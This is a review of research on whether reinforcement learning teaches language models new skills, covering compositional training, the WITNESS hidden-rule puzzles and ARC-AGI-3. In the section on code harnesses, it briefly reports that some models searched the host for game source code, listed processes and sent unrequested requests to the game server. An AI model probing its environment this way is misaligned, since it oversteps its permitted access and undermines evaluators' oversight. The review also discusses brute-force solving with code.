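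Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new skills or only sharpens existing ones, so that a model more often gives correct answers it previously gave occasionally. If it only sharpens existing skills, success on an apparently new kind of problem may come mostly from pretraining.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for sharpening. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Models did better after reinforcement learning when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. In one comparison of 32-billion-parameter models on a mathematics benchmark, the original model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when Yue and colleagues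 read the answers to the hardest problems, they found at least one with valid reasoning for most of them.

A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises its success rate on the first to 90% but lowers it on the second to zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 1% to 45%. But given 1,000 attempts, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained one could solve only the first.

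Sun and colleagues designed part of DELTA to look for a counterexample. They used Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The factory can remove the first colour on a robot's tape and route the robot according to that colour, or add a colour to the end. The researchers invented a text notation for factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen either in pretraining.

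In the HAS family, the factory must accept exactly those robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles with 128 attempts at each. After training on 742 puzzles from the family, it solved all the test puzzles.

Ordinary GRPO failed here because when every attempt scores zero, none is above average and the model has nothing to learn from. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for the share of test tapes that the factory handled correctly. Training with this reward alone soon stopped helping and produced almost no complete solutions. But when they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward after this warm-up, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose to nearly 100%. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) similarly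 concludes that reinforcement learning can teach a model behaviour it almost never produced originally, provided the reward is correct and frequent enough.

The published answers to one puzzle suggest that the model learned to make a general idea it already had work in a new notation. Before training, its plan was already to keep track of how much of BRRR had been seen, which is the standard way to search for a sequence. But its factory rejected any robot whose tape began with the wrong colour, so it would have rejected RBRRR. It also left out the node types that the notation requires. After training, its factory went back to the appropriate earlier stage after a mismatch and carried on.

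A model that fails all 128 attempts at a puzzle could still have a small chance of solving it. If all 100 test puzzles had 128 attempts each, 12,800 failures would suggest an average success rate below about 1 in 4,000. Someone who favours the sharpening view could therefore say that training amplified extremely rare solutions. The result is still strong evidence against a practical version of that view, in which a model can only learn what it already gets right within a hundred or so attempts.

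The warm-up did not work for every family. In PREPEND, the factory has to put a sequence such as BR at the front of the tape, and the model never produced a complete solution. Factories can add colours only at the end, so on a red and blue tape, one solution is to add yellow, blue and red, move the front colour to the end until yellow is at the front, and then remove the yellow. Partial credit may also have been less useful here, because an almost correct PREPEND factory can produce the wrong tape every time, whereas a HAS factory that rejects everything is still correct on every tape without the sequence.

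Practice on other families could replace the warm-up only if they were similar enough to HAS. After some basic puzzles, training on REGEX, where the factory recognises patterns in the tape, led to near-complete success on HAS. Training on COMPR, where the factory treats the tape as a binary number and compares it with another, did not, although the two families were about equally difficult.

### Learning a combination from known parts

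In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network from scratch so they knew exactly what its pretraining contained. The network learned rules for replacing strings of letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce a long string to one letter, often with too little room in the output to apply the rules one by one.

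During reinforcement learning, the network began to take valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step instead of going through "bc". On the two hardest groups of problems, the original network had solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, while the trained one could solve such problems within 16. Part of this gap comes from the limit on output length, since the original network might have solved more with a higher limit. But the shortcuts were new procedures, built entirely from known rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar results when Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, was trained to simplify logic circuits.

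Evidence is mixed on whether a model can learn to combine skills without any examples of combinations. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught models individual functions that transform strings. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to apply one function to the result of another, and they could also do this with unseen combinations and longer chains than in training. Supervised training on the same data did not have this effect. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), which used chains of algebra problems, a model that could solve the individual parts made no progress with reinforcement learning unless it had already seen some two-part examples.

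*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Qu gave three small models different amounts of supervised training, then the same reinforcement learning on sequences of two to four operations. The table shows the percentage of attempts that were correct before and after reinforcement learning.

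| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 / 17.2 | 0.1 / 23.4 | 0.5 / 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 / 0 | 0 / 47.6 | 0 / 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 / 45.2 | 54.8 / 97.9 | 4.6 / 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 / 98.8 | 96.0 / 98.9 | 19.2 / 86.8 |

After separate training on F and G, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but only Gemma learned to combine them. According to its training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which gave reinforcement learning a few correct solutions to reinforce. A model that can carry out each operation therefore may not learn to combine them if it never happens to do so correctly. This could also explain the conflict between Yuan and colleagues and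 *Select and Improve*, if the models in Yuan and colleagues' study occasionally produced a complete solution and those in *Select and Improve* never did.

Where a model already combines skills fairly often, the effect looks more like sharpening. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) tested recombination in tasks such as translating commands into actions. For a Llama model, reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward raised accuracy from 11.9% to 18.5% on commands with longer outputs than in training, and from 69.0% to 71.5% on new combinations with "turn left". Most of the benefit came in the model's first answer, and with more attempts the supervised model did about as well.

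### Training on single skills or on whole tasks

These experiments suggest that the form of the training tasks matters, and He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this directly. They describe each task by a dependency graph, in which every node is one use of a skill and an arrow means that one step needs the result of another. They distinguish three levels:

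- In a single-skill chain, the model repeats one skill, such as inserting several numbers into a list. A longer chain is harder only because of its length.
- In a multi-skill chain, it switches between skills, such as inserting and deleting.
- In a branch-merge graph, it works on separate branches and later combines their results. For example, it splits a list of numbers in half repeatedly, summarises each part, and merges the summaries.

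An atomic problem requires one step. Given the list [1, 2, 3], the model might have to insert 4 at position 2, counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A compound problem might add two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, and the model gives only the final list, [2, 5, 4, 3]. He and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on atomic problems and another on compound ones, with the same number of training steps. The problems had lengths of 5 to 10 in training and up to 30 in the tests.

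Atomic training often improved accuracy on atomic problems but helped little on compound ones. Compound training improved accuracy on compound problems and generally did about as well as atomic training on atomic ones. Its advantage on compound problems was larger when the model had to switch between skills, and two models from other families showed the same pattern. The advantage was largest on branch-merge problems, where accuracy on longer problems was near zero after atomic training, though it also fell sharply with length after compound training.

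The comparison isn't perfectly even, because a compound problem with ten operations gives ten times as much practice as an atomic one in the same number of training steps. On the branch-merge tasks, the model could also solve nearly all the atomic problems before training. A model trained with GRPO learns almost nothing from problems it always solves, so atomic training may hardly have changed it. The branch-merge result shows that such training is useless for compound tasks, but it isn't a strong test of whether newly learned skills transfer.

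He and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a small test in which a model had to call software functions once or several times per request. Other research supports training on combinations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding two-part problems to training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models coped with more numbers and with arrangements of operations absent from training. Balanced expressions such as $(3+5)\times(8-2)$ were easier for the models than nested ones such as $3+(5\times(8-2))$.

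In DELTA, training on single features was enough for success on combined scenes, which seems to contradict He and colleagues. But each of DELTA's single-feature problems already required a complete program with movement and collisions, whereas the atomic list problems never required the model to carry a result forward to another step.

### How single-skill errors limit composed tasks

He and colleagues also prove a bound on how often a model fails at a composed task of $T$ steps:

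$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T \times \varepsilon_{\text{atom}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{atom}}$ is the model's error rate on single-skill problems drawn from the training distribution. The coverage factor $C_T$ measures how well those problems match the situations that arise in the composed task, where a situation is a skill paired with its exact input. For each situation $c$, let $n(c)$ be the expected number of times it occurs in a run without earlier mistakes, and let $q(c)$ be its share of single-skill training. $C_T$ is the largest value of $n(c)/q(c)$.

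Suppose a composed task has ten steps, nine in situation A and one in situation B. If 90% of the training problems are A and 10% are B, the ratio of steps to training share is 10 for both, since $9/0.9 = 1/0.1 = 10$. A model with a 1% error rate on single-skill problems then fails at most 10% of composed tasks. If B makes up 1% of training, its ratio is $1/0.01 = 100$, and the bound rises to 100%, which is uninformative.

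A model that is always right in situation A and always wrong in situation B makes errors on only 1% of the training problems but fails every composed task.

The proof adds up the chances of a first mistake at each step. If $e(c)$ is the error rate in situation $c$, then

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le \sum_c n(c)\,e(c) \le C_T \sum_c q(c)\,e(c) = C_T \times \varepsilon_{\text{atom}}.$$

Even with perfectly matched training, $C_T$ equals $T$ because errors compound over a longer task. Poor coverage makes $C_T$ larger. Switching between skills can reduce coverage because it produces inputs that are rare when each skill appears alone. In a branch-merge task, the model may also have to choose which of several available steps to do next. No single-skill problem contains such a choice, so the bound doesn't apply.

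The bound assumes that a model is as reliable at a step inside a long task as it is when that step is a separate problem. This is optimistic, because in a long task the model also has to keep track of its earlier results.

Transfer in the other direction, from composed tasks to single steps, is easier to guarantee. If a mistake on the first step always ruins the composed task, a model that fails 5% of composed tasks can get at most 5% of first steps wrong. This guarantee covers only inputs that occur at the first step. If every task began with an empty list, for instance, it would not cover inserting a number into a full one.

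### Skills missing from training

He and colleagues also tested whether compound training helps with tasks that need a skill absent from training. One model learned to build search trees, which arrange single numbers so that smaller ones go to the left and larger ones to the right. It was then tested on points with two coordinates, which it had to split along one coordinate or the other. Another model learned to connect numbers according to the difference between them and was tested on connecting points in a plane according to distance. The gains on both tests were small, and training directly on the new task helped much more. By contrast, the trained models kept their advantage over the original model when only the shape of the trees or the density of connections changed.

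Two other tests presented familiar tasks as stories, one about booking clinic appointments and one about travelling between planets. The gains on these tests were also modest. The model had to work out the underlying problem from the story before it could use what it had learned, and it had not practised this in training.

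## WITNESS: puzzle games with unseen hidden rules

In DELTA's test of periodic motion, the physics stayed the same and the prompt described the scene. A stricter test changes the rules and leaves the model to discover them. *WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of puzzle games built for this purpose.

The games imitate *The Witness*, a 2016 video game in which the player draws a line through a grid from a start to a goal. Each game has hidden rules about which lines count as solutions. One rule in the original requires the line to separate black squares from white ones. A language model receives the board as text and has six actions: four moves, one that submits the finished line and one that restarts the level. The effects of submitting and restarting are given, but the model has to find out which direction each move goes. If a submitted line breaks a rule, the game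 rejects it and highlights the squares involved.

One solved level often isn't enough to identify the rule. Suppose a level has a black square (B) next to a white one (W).

```
         goal
+---+---+
| B | W |
+---+---+
start
```

The line right, right, up leaves both squares on the same side, so the game rejects it. The line right, up, right passes between them and wins. The model could infer either that the line must separate the colours or that it must turn upwards after one step. A second level with three squares in the order white, white, black would rule out the second explanation, because its shortest solution turns upwards after two steps.

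### What each set of games holds back

| Set | Games | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 22 | 8 games with one rule each from *The Witness*, 14 with generated rules |
| Validation, recombination | 4 | Training rules from *The Witness* in new combinations |
| Validation, new primitives | 4 | Generated rules absent from training |
| Private test | 17 | Generated rules absent from training |

Each training game based on *The Witness* uses only one of that game's rules, so the model never practises two of them together. The recombination games therefore resemble the harder of Gangloff and Hůla's two tests, in which rules from separate groups were combined for the first time. However, the rules of *The Witness* are publicly documented, so a language model may have read about them, and about puzzles that combine them, during pretraining. The games with generated rules are a cleaner test for this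 reason. Ning and colleagues use "held out" to mean only that a rule or combination was absent from the reinforcement learning.

### Generating rules and checking that they are new

A program called WitnessForge turns a plain-language description of a rule into a complete game. It first writes two separate implementations of the rule and compares them on every possible line through a set of test boards. If they still disagree after several rounds of corrections, it discards the rule. It also checks that more lines count as solutions without the rule, to confirm that the rule has an effect.

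To check for novelty, the program compares the rule with an archive of existing ones. It also rejects rules that only restrict the length of the line. Ning and colleagues say that passing these checks is evidence that a rule differs from the archived rules on the tested boards, but not that it is new to a pretrained model.

A rule can also pass the check and still closely resemble a training rule. A rule about separating three colours would accept different lines from a rule about separating two, but a model that had learned one would probably find the other easily. A "new primitive" in WITNESS can therefore be anything from a variation on a training rule to something quite unlike it, and the benchmark doesn't measure how different they are.

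WitnessForge then generates levels and discards those that simple strategies can solve or that random play solves more than four times in 1,000. These and other filters removed 97% of candidate levels. The program also keeps a list of plausible wrong rules and makes sure that each is broken by at least one level's solution, as with the three-square level above. Finally, a language model plays the game without knowing the rule, to test whether a player can discover it. The whole process rejected 5 of 42 candidate rules, most often because models could not learn them. Testing with language models helps keep out games that nobody could solve, but it also favours rules that language models can discover.

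### Scoring a level

Ning and colleagues score efficiency as well as success. They took their measure, relative human action efficiency (RHAE), from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar games played without instructions. If human players need $h$ actions for a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$\min\left(\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right).$$

The human figure is the average number of actions in successful plays by members of the research team who had not seen the rules, including actions from failed attempts and restarts. If they needed 30 actions and the agent needs 40, the agent scores $(30/40)^2$, or about 0.56. If the agent needs 60, it scores 0.25. An agent that hasn't solved a level after 300 actions scores zero for it, and the game ends.

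Later levels count for more, with a weight equal to the level's number. Suppose an agent solves the first level as efficiently as people do, the second in twice as many actions and the third in 40 actions instead of 30, then fails the fourth. Over the first five levels, its score is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.5625}{1+2+3+4+5} \approx 0.21,$$

or 21 out of 100. If it had matched people's efficiency on all three levels, it would have scored 40. A low score can thus mean that the agent fails levels or that it solves them slowly. Each private game has 20 levels, and Ning and colleagues report one score for the first five and another for all twenty.

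### Training on hidden rules

Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on the 22 training games. The model earned 1 point for each solved level and half a point for finishing all ten of a game's training levels, and it lost 0.005 points each time the harness (the software that connects a model to the game) prompted it. They switched off thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Training lasted 30 iterations, with eight attempts at each game per iteration.

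Training raised the model's score on the first five levels of the private games from 2.1 to 5.4. Over five runs of each game, the model solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67. These levels have rules absent from training, so the gains are evidence of structural generalisation, but the model still solved only 1.4 levels per run on average, up from 0.8.

Thinking before answering helps about as much as training. With thinking on, the untrained model scored 6.4 on the same games and solved 112 levels. On the private games, Ning and colleagues tested the trained model only with thinking off, so it is unclear whether combining training and thinking would add the two gains together.

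Scores also rose on both groups of validation games. The model started near zero on games with new primitives, but by the end of training it did about as well on them as on the recombination games. Ning and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned a general skill rather than particular patterns. But each group has only four games, and the researchers used the validation scores to choose which version of the model to keep, so the result on the private games is better evidence.

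Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, did not improve under the same training. Its reward on the training games did not rise either, so its result is not evidence about generalisation. It also belongs to an older generation of models, so its size may not be the only reason it failed to learn.

Another experiment used four training games that each had an alternative set of levels, with the same rules but some different boards. Averaged over these games, the 27-billion-parameter model completed about two levels per run on either set before training and about four after ten iterations. After 30 iterations it completed 2.9 on the familiar set and 3.2 on the alternative one, so it had lost part of the gain but did no worse on the alternative set. The test is limited because the alternative sets replaced only two to six levels per game. In CoinRun, by contrast, agents trained on 100 levels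 failed a third of new ones. A pretrained model that trains on no more than ten levels per game may have less need to memorise them, since it already has some general ability to read a board and plan a route.

Ning and colleagues also tried to reward discovery more directly. The harness lets the model keep a written list of its guesses about the rules. One version of the training gave more credit to the response that first proposed a guess if that guess was still on the list at the end of a successful attempt. This worked no better than giving every response in an attempt the same credit. One reason may be that a wrong guess can stay on the list if nothing in the game contradicts it.

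### Four tests outside the puzzles

Ning and colleagues used four existing benchmarks, this time with thinking turned on, to test whether the training helped with other kinds of rule discovery.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Before | After | Change | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CipherBank | Messages in invented ciphers decoded exactly | 73.8% | 78.6% | +4.8 | Above zero |
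| PhysGym | Physical laws found by experiment | 44.7% | 48.1% | +3.4 | Lower end at zero |
| WILT | Wrong hypotheses ruled out in five experiments | 86.3% | 88.6% | +2.3 | Above zero |
| Failing-to-Falsify | Tests that do not fit the model's own hypothesis | 50.7% | 55.4% | +6.1 | Includes zero |
| Average | – | – | – | +4.1 | 2.1 to 6.2 |

(The change for Failing-to-Falsify compares matched cases only, so it differs from the gap between the two averages.)

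Failing-to-Falsify uses a classic psychology task in which the player learns that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. A player who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" and tests 8, 10, 12 will get a "yes" even if the real rule is "any increasing numbers". Testing 1, 2, 3, which does not fit the suspected rule, would reveal the mistake. The gain on this benchmark was the largest of the four but also the least certain.

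The average gain is probably real for this trained model, but the intervals do not show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated. It is also unclear which part of the training caused the gain, because Ning and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same puzzles with the rules stated. If such a model improved as much on the four benchmarks, practice at discovering rules would not be the reason for the gain.

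Ning and five of the paper's eight other authors, including the company's founder, work at Fleet AI. According to Fleet's *About Us* page, the company builds "training gyms for agents", so it has a commercial interest in evidence that such training transfers. The training and validation games are public, so other researchers can repeat the experiments on them, but they can't inspect the private games.

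### Giving the model the rules

A model can fail a level either because it has not found the rule or because it cannot work out a line that obeys it. To separate these causes, Ning and colleagues wrote a rule card for each validation game and added it to the model's prompt. The card states the rules and what each action does.

The extra text could help even if the rules did not, so they also tested a control text of about the same length. It explained the actions and gave general advice, such as deleting a rule as soon as an observation contradicts it and choosing tests that distinguish between possible explanations. It did not state any of the game's rules.

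The table shows the score on the first five levels, followed by the number of runs, out of 40, in which the model solved all five. Thinking was off for all models.

| Model | No extra text | Control text | Rule card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-5 | 59.9 (30) | 63.6 (34) | 97.8 (40) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 (25) | 68.8 (30) | 98.6 (40) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 8.0 (5) | 9.1 (6) | 10.1 (6) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after 10 iterations of training | 15.9 (7) | 20.2 (8) | 47.7 (31) |

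Anthropic's Opus-5 solved every level when it had the rules, so its difficulty on these levels was in discovering them. The card barely helped the untrained Qwen model, which had trouble playing by the rules even when it had them. Its low score without the card is therefore weak evidence about how well it can discover them.

When Opus-5 didn't know the rules, it lost more points by taking extra actions than by failing levels. With the control text, it lost 36 points. It solved all five levels in 34 of 40 runs, so unsolved levels can account for at most 15 of those points, and at least 21 came from solving levels less efficiently than people. The human players also had to discover the rules, and their action counts include that exploration. Opus-5's score of 97.8 with the card therefore doesn't mean that it plays as efficiently as a person who already knows the rules.

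Training raised the Qwen model's score by 8 points without the card and by 38 points with it. More surprisingly, the model seems to have learned mostly how to act on a rule, although its training prompts never stated the rules. It may have learned this by working from its own written guesses. Its ability to discover rules probably improved much less, since better play could account for some of the 8 points.

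The score of 47.7 may understate how well the trained model can use a rule. With the card, the model reached its output limit before choosing any moves in 57% of its responses, and the harness then made a random move for it.

A similar experiment on simpler boards gave a clearer result. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) has 70 games with hidden rules, in which the whole state is a short string of characters. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of them without the rules and 69 with them. These games seem to require little planning once the player knows the rules, so nearly all of the difficulty is in discovering them. In WITNESS a player also has to find a valid line through a grid, which the untrained Qwen model could seldom do.

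### Later levels as a test of size

The first five levels of each private game have small grids and introduce the rules. The other fifteen are mostly larger or harder, so the game also tests generalisation to larger levels. Ning and colleagues tested 18 models on the private games, running each model five times on each game. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Score, first five levels | Score, all twenty levels | Levels solved, of 1,700 | Games completed, of 85 runs |
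|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable-5 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 414 | 2 |
| Opus-5 | 30.6 | 9.4 | 405 | 2 |
| GPT-6-Astra-Pro | 29.8 | 12.8 | 399 | 10 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.6 | 11.3 | 389 | 10 |
| Kimi-K3 | 24.6 | 3.1 | 249 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.4 | 0.5 | 112 | 0 |

Anthropic's Fable-5 did best on the first five levels, but OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra-Pro did best over all twenty. The two models solved almost the same number of levels, but GPT-6-Astra-Pro was more likely to finish a game and got stuck earlier in most runs. It solved half of its levels in the ten runs it completed. In its other 75 runs, it solved only 2.7 levels on average, compared with 4.5 in Fable-5's unfinished runs. Each model played each game five times, so the ten completed runs could come from as few as two games.

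The longer score depends on how well a model discovers rules as well as how well it copes with larger grids. A model reaches level 6 only if it has solved the first five, so one that is bad at discovering rules seldom reaches a large grid. A model that does get there may have a slightly wrong rule that worked on the small grids, and may fail because of that rather than the grid's size. Giving the models the rule card and letting them play all twenty levels would separate these causes. Ning and colleagues' experiment with the card stopped after five levels, so the 97.8 for Opus-5 doesn't show how it would do on the larger grids.

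These tests ran from late July to mid-September 2026, so newer models may do better. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), published in October, tested GPT-6 Astra and the newer Opus 5.5 on a different set of unfamiliar games. It includes notes on which rules some older models discovered, but none for these two. It warns that a high score alone doesn't establish that a model found every hidden rule, and the same caution applies to solved levels in WITNESS.

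### Text boards, images and code

For some models, the score also depends heavily on the harness. When Ning and colleagues replaced the text board with a 64×64 grid of pixels, the score of Opus-5 hardly changed, but Kimi-K3 fell from 24.6 to 8.7 and Opus-4.8 from 22.8 to 11.0. The games and rules were the same, so the drops are an effect of the interface, like the effect of new textures in the maze tests of Wan-R1.

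Letting the models write and run code had the opposite effect. In the standard harness, a model can only reason in text and choose actions. Ning and colleagues also used a harness from *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It keeps a Python session open throughout the game, so the model can write a program and reuse it on later levels.

They rescored these runs in two ways. The first excludes levels that a program solved without the model's involvement or by brute force. Brute force includes submitting at least three wrong lines in one run of the code. The second, stricter version counts a level only if the model worked out the winning moves without code. In both versions, levels after the first excluded one in a run also don't count.

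| Model | Standard harness | With code | Excluding brute force | Winning moves found without code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-5 | 30.6 | 68.1 | 55.3 | 4.4 |
| Opus-4.8 | 22.8 | 59.9 | 37.2 | 0.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 24.6 | 48.0 | 42.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.4 | 26.6 | 23.5 | 5.9 |

The figure of 4.4 means that Opus-5 nearly always used code early in the game when it was available. Opus-5 can still play without code, since it scored 30.6 in the standard harness. The results for the two Opus models are less certain than the others because they come from two runs of each game instead of five. Ning and colleagues stopped at two runs because Anthropic's content filter often blocked the models' responses.

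A model can solve a level without knowing the rule by writing a program that submits one line after another until the game accepts one. It can also write its guess about the rule as a program and search for a line that satisfies it. This second use of code is closer to what the test is meant to measure, because it requires a good guess. The stricter score excludes both uses. The less strict score excludes the clearest cases of brute force, and Opus-5 still reached 55.3 on it, so trial and error by program probably doesn't explain most of its improvement.

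Some models with code access also searched the computer for the games' source code, listed its running processes and sent requests to the game server that its instructions did not mention. None of these attempts revealed hidden information about the games.

Code helps more in some games with hidden rules than in others. Battleday and colleagues found that Opus 5 did no better on their 20 hardest games with the same Prime Agent harness than without it. Those games give a program less to search than a grid with many possible lines does. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness designed for discovering rules, which did help on a public sample of 21 *DiG-bench* games. The model writes its current theory of the game as a program, and the harness checks it against every move so far. At a medium reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 games with this harness and 11 without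 it. At the maximum setting it won 21 with the harness and 19 without, so much of the advantage disappeared when the model could reason for longer.

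## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games played without instructions

Every WITNESS puzzle involves drawing a line through a grid, so part of what a model learns in one game applies to the next. ARC-AGI-3, from which Ning and colleagues took their scoring, has 135 handmade games with much less in common. The player isn't told the rules, the goal or what the controls do.

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each game shows a 64×64 grid in 16 colours and accepts some of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any square. Nothing moves between turns. A game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels add mechanics and combine them with earlier ones. According to the launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers avoided games that only scale up a single mechanic, so the benchmark mainly tests structural generalisation. They also compared games in pairs, and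 considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, which anyone can play, 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and 55 fully private games, which it keeps for a competition. The private games are harder, and ARC Prize designed their mechanics to overlap little with those of the public games. It keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard. To show how little anyone can conclude from these scores, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

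Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person does. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48%.

As in WITNESS, the score for a level depends on the square of the ratio of the human action count to the agent's. The human count is the median among people who finished the level. Official runs stop at five times that count, when the score for the level could be only 4%. To score 100%, a model has to finish every level, but it can make up for slow levels with fast ones.

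### Playing ls20

The public game ls20 has four controls, which move the player up, down, left and right. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes its levels in an early preview version. In the first level, the player has to reach an exit door that opens only if a key has the right shape. An object on the board, called the transformer, changes the key's shape. A bar shows how many steps remain before the level restarts.

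The second level adds pellets that refill the step counter. In the third, the key's colour matters too, and by the eighth the player can see only part of the board. The key's rotation also has to match, as *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo* explains.

The first level is small enough that random play wins about once in 355 attempts. But a player who gets through it by luck may not have noticed that the transformer changed the key, and will probably get stuck later. Models made this kind of mistake in other games. In ka59, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real mechanic, and the model never recovered.

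ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays from spring 2026. In the most common failure, the models identified what an action did but not how it helped to reach the goal. They also mistook new games for familiar ones. For instance, GPT-5.5 played the game ls20 as if it were Breakout.

### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only its visible replies and notes from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between turns and summarise long conversations. The table shows the best published scores. ARC Prize bases its official scores on the semi-private games.

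| Model | Date (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79.3% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6 Astra figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives both scores for Fable 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

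The latest score in ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to November 20, is GPT-6.2's 100%. The list gives one score per model without naming the harness. The scores for GPT-6 and Fable 5.2 match their Provider Adapter scores, while those from July are Standard scores, so comparing them exaggerates the progress since July. With the Standard harness, the best score has risen from 30% to 79% since then.

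### Memory, code and the form of the board

Part of the rise came from letting the model retain more information between turns. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. Keeping its reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

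But memory doesn't explain the improvement within the Standard column or the difference between OpenAI's two models. With its memory preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games. About five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter, even at the lowest reasoning setting. The newer model must have been better at the games, whether because it reasons better in general or because it had practised on similar ones.

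Code that searches for solutions is less likely to explain the official scores, because ARC Prize's own harness gives models no tools, though a developer could still run tools behind its API. Code has mattered much more on the public games. Zeng and colleagues report that Fable 5 finished all 25 public games with their program-writing harness, Schema, but only 14 with an ordinary coding harness.

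An agent can use code to search either the game itself or a simulator of the game that it writes. Rudakov and colleagues' program searches the game itself. It has no language model and learns nothing in advance. It keeps a map of every screen it has seen and heads for the nearest action it hasn't tried. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 preview levels, with up to 96,000 actions per game. ARC-AGI-3's scoring gives this approach almost no credit, since an agent that needs ten times as many actions as a person scores 1%. Searching inside a simulator uses no game actions.

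The second method works only if the agent has understood the rules. In *PRO-LONG* (2026), as in Schema, the agent checks its simulator against its recorded moves. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra this harness, the model wrote a maze solver for one game, then added separate programs for combat and for guards on patrol. Reusing code is also risky. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) finds that the most damaging errors came from fixed values that an agent carried into a task where they no longer held.

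Some early failures may have come mainly from trouble reading the board. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. The model failed after more than 200 actions when it saw the board as a grid of numbers. It finished in 12 to 24 actions with an image, and in six with an image, a description and the ability to run code. People need about ten. Banwait ran each version only once, so the exact counts are unreliable. Battleday and colleagues rewrote five public games as short strings of text, and the same model finished every level. The text versions also required less spatial reasoning, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of perception either.

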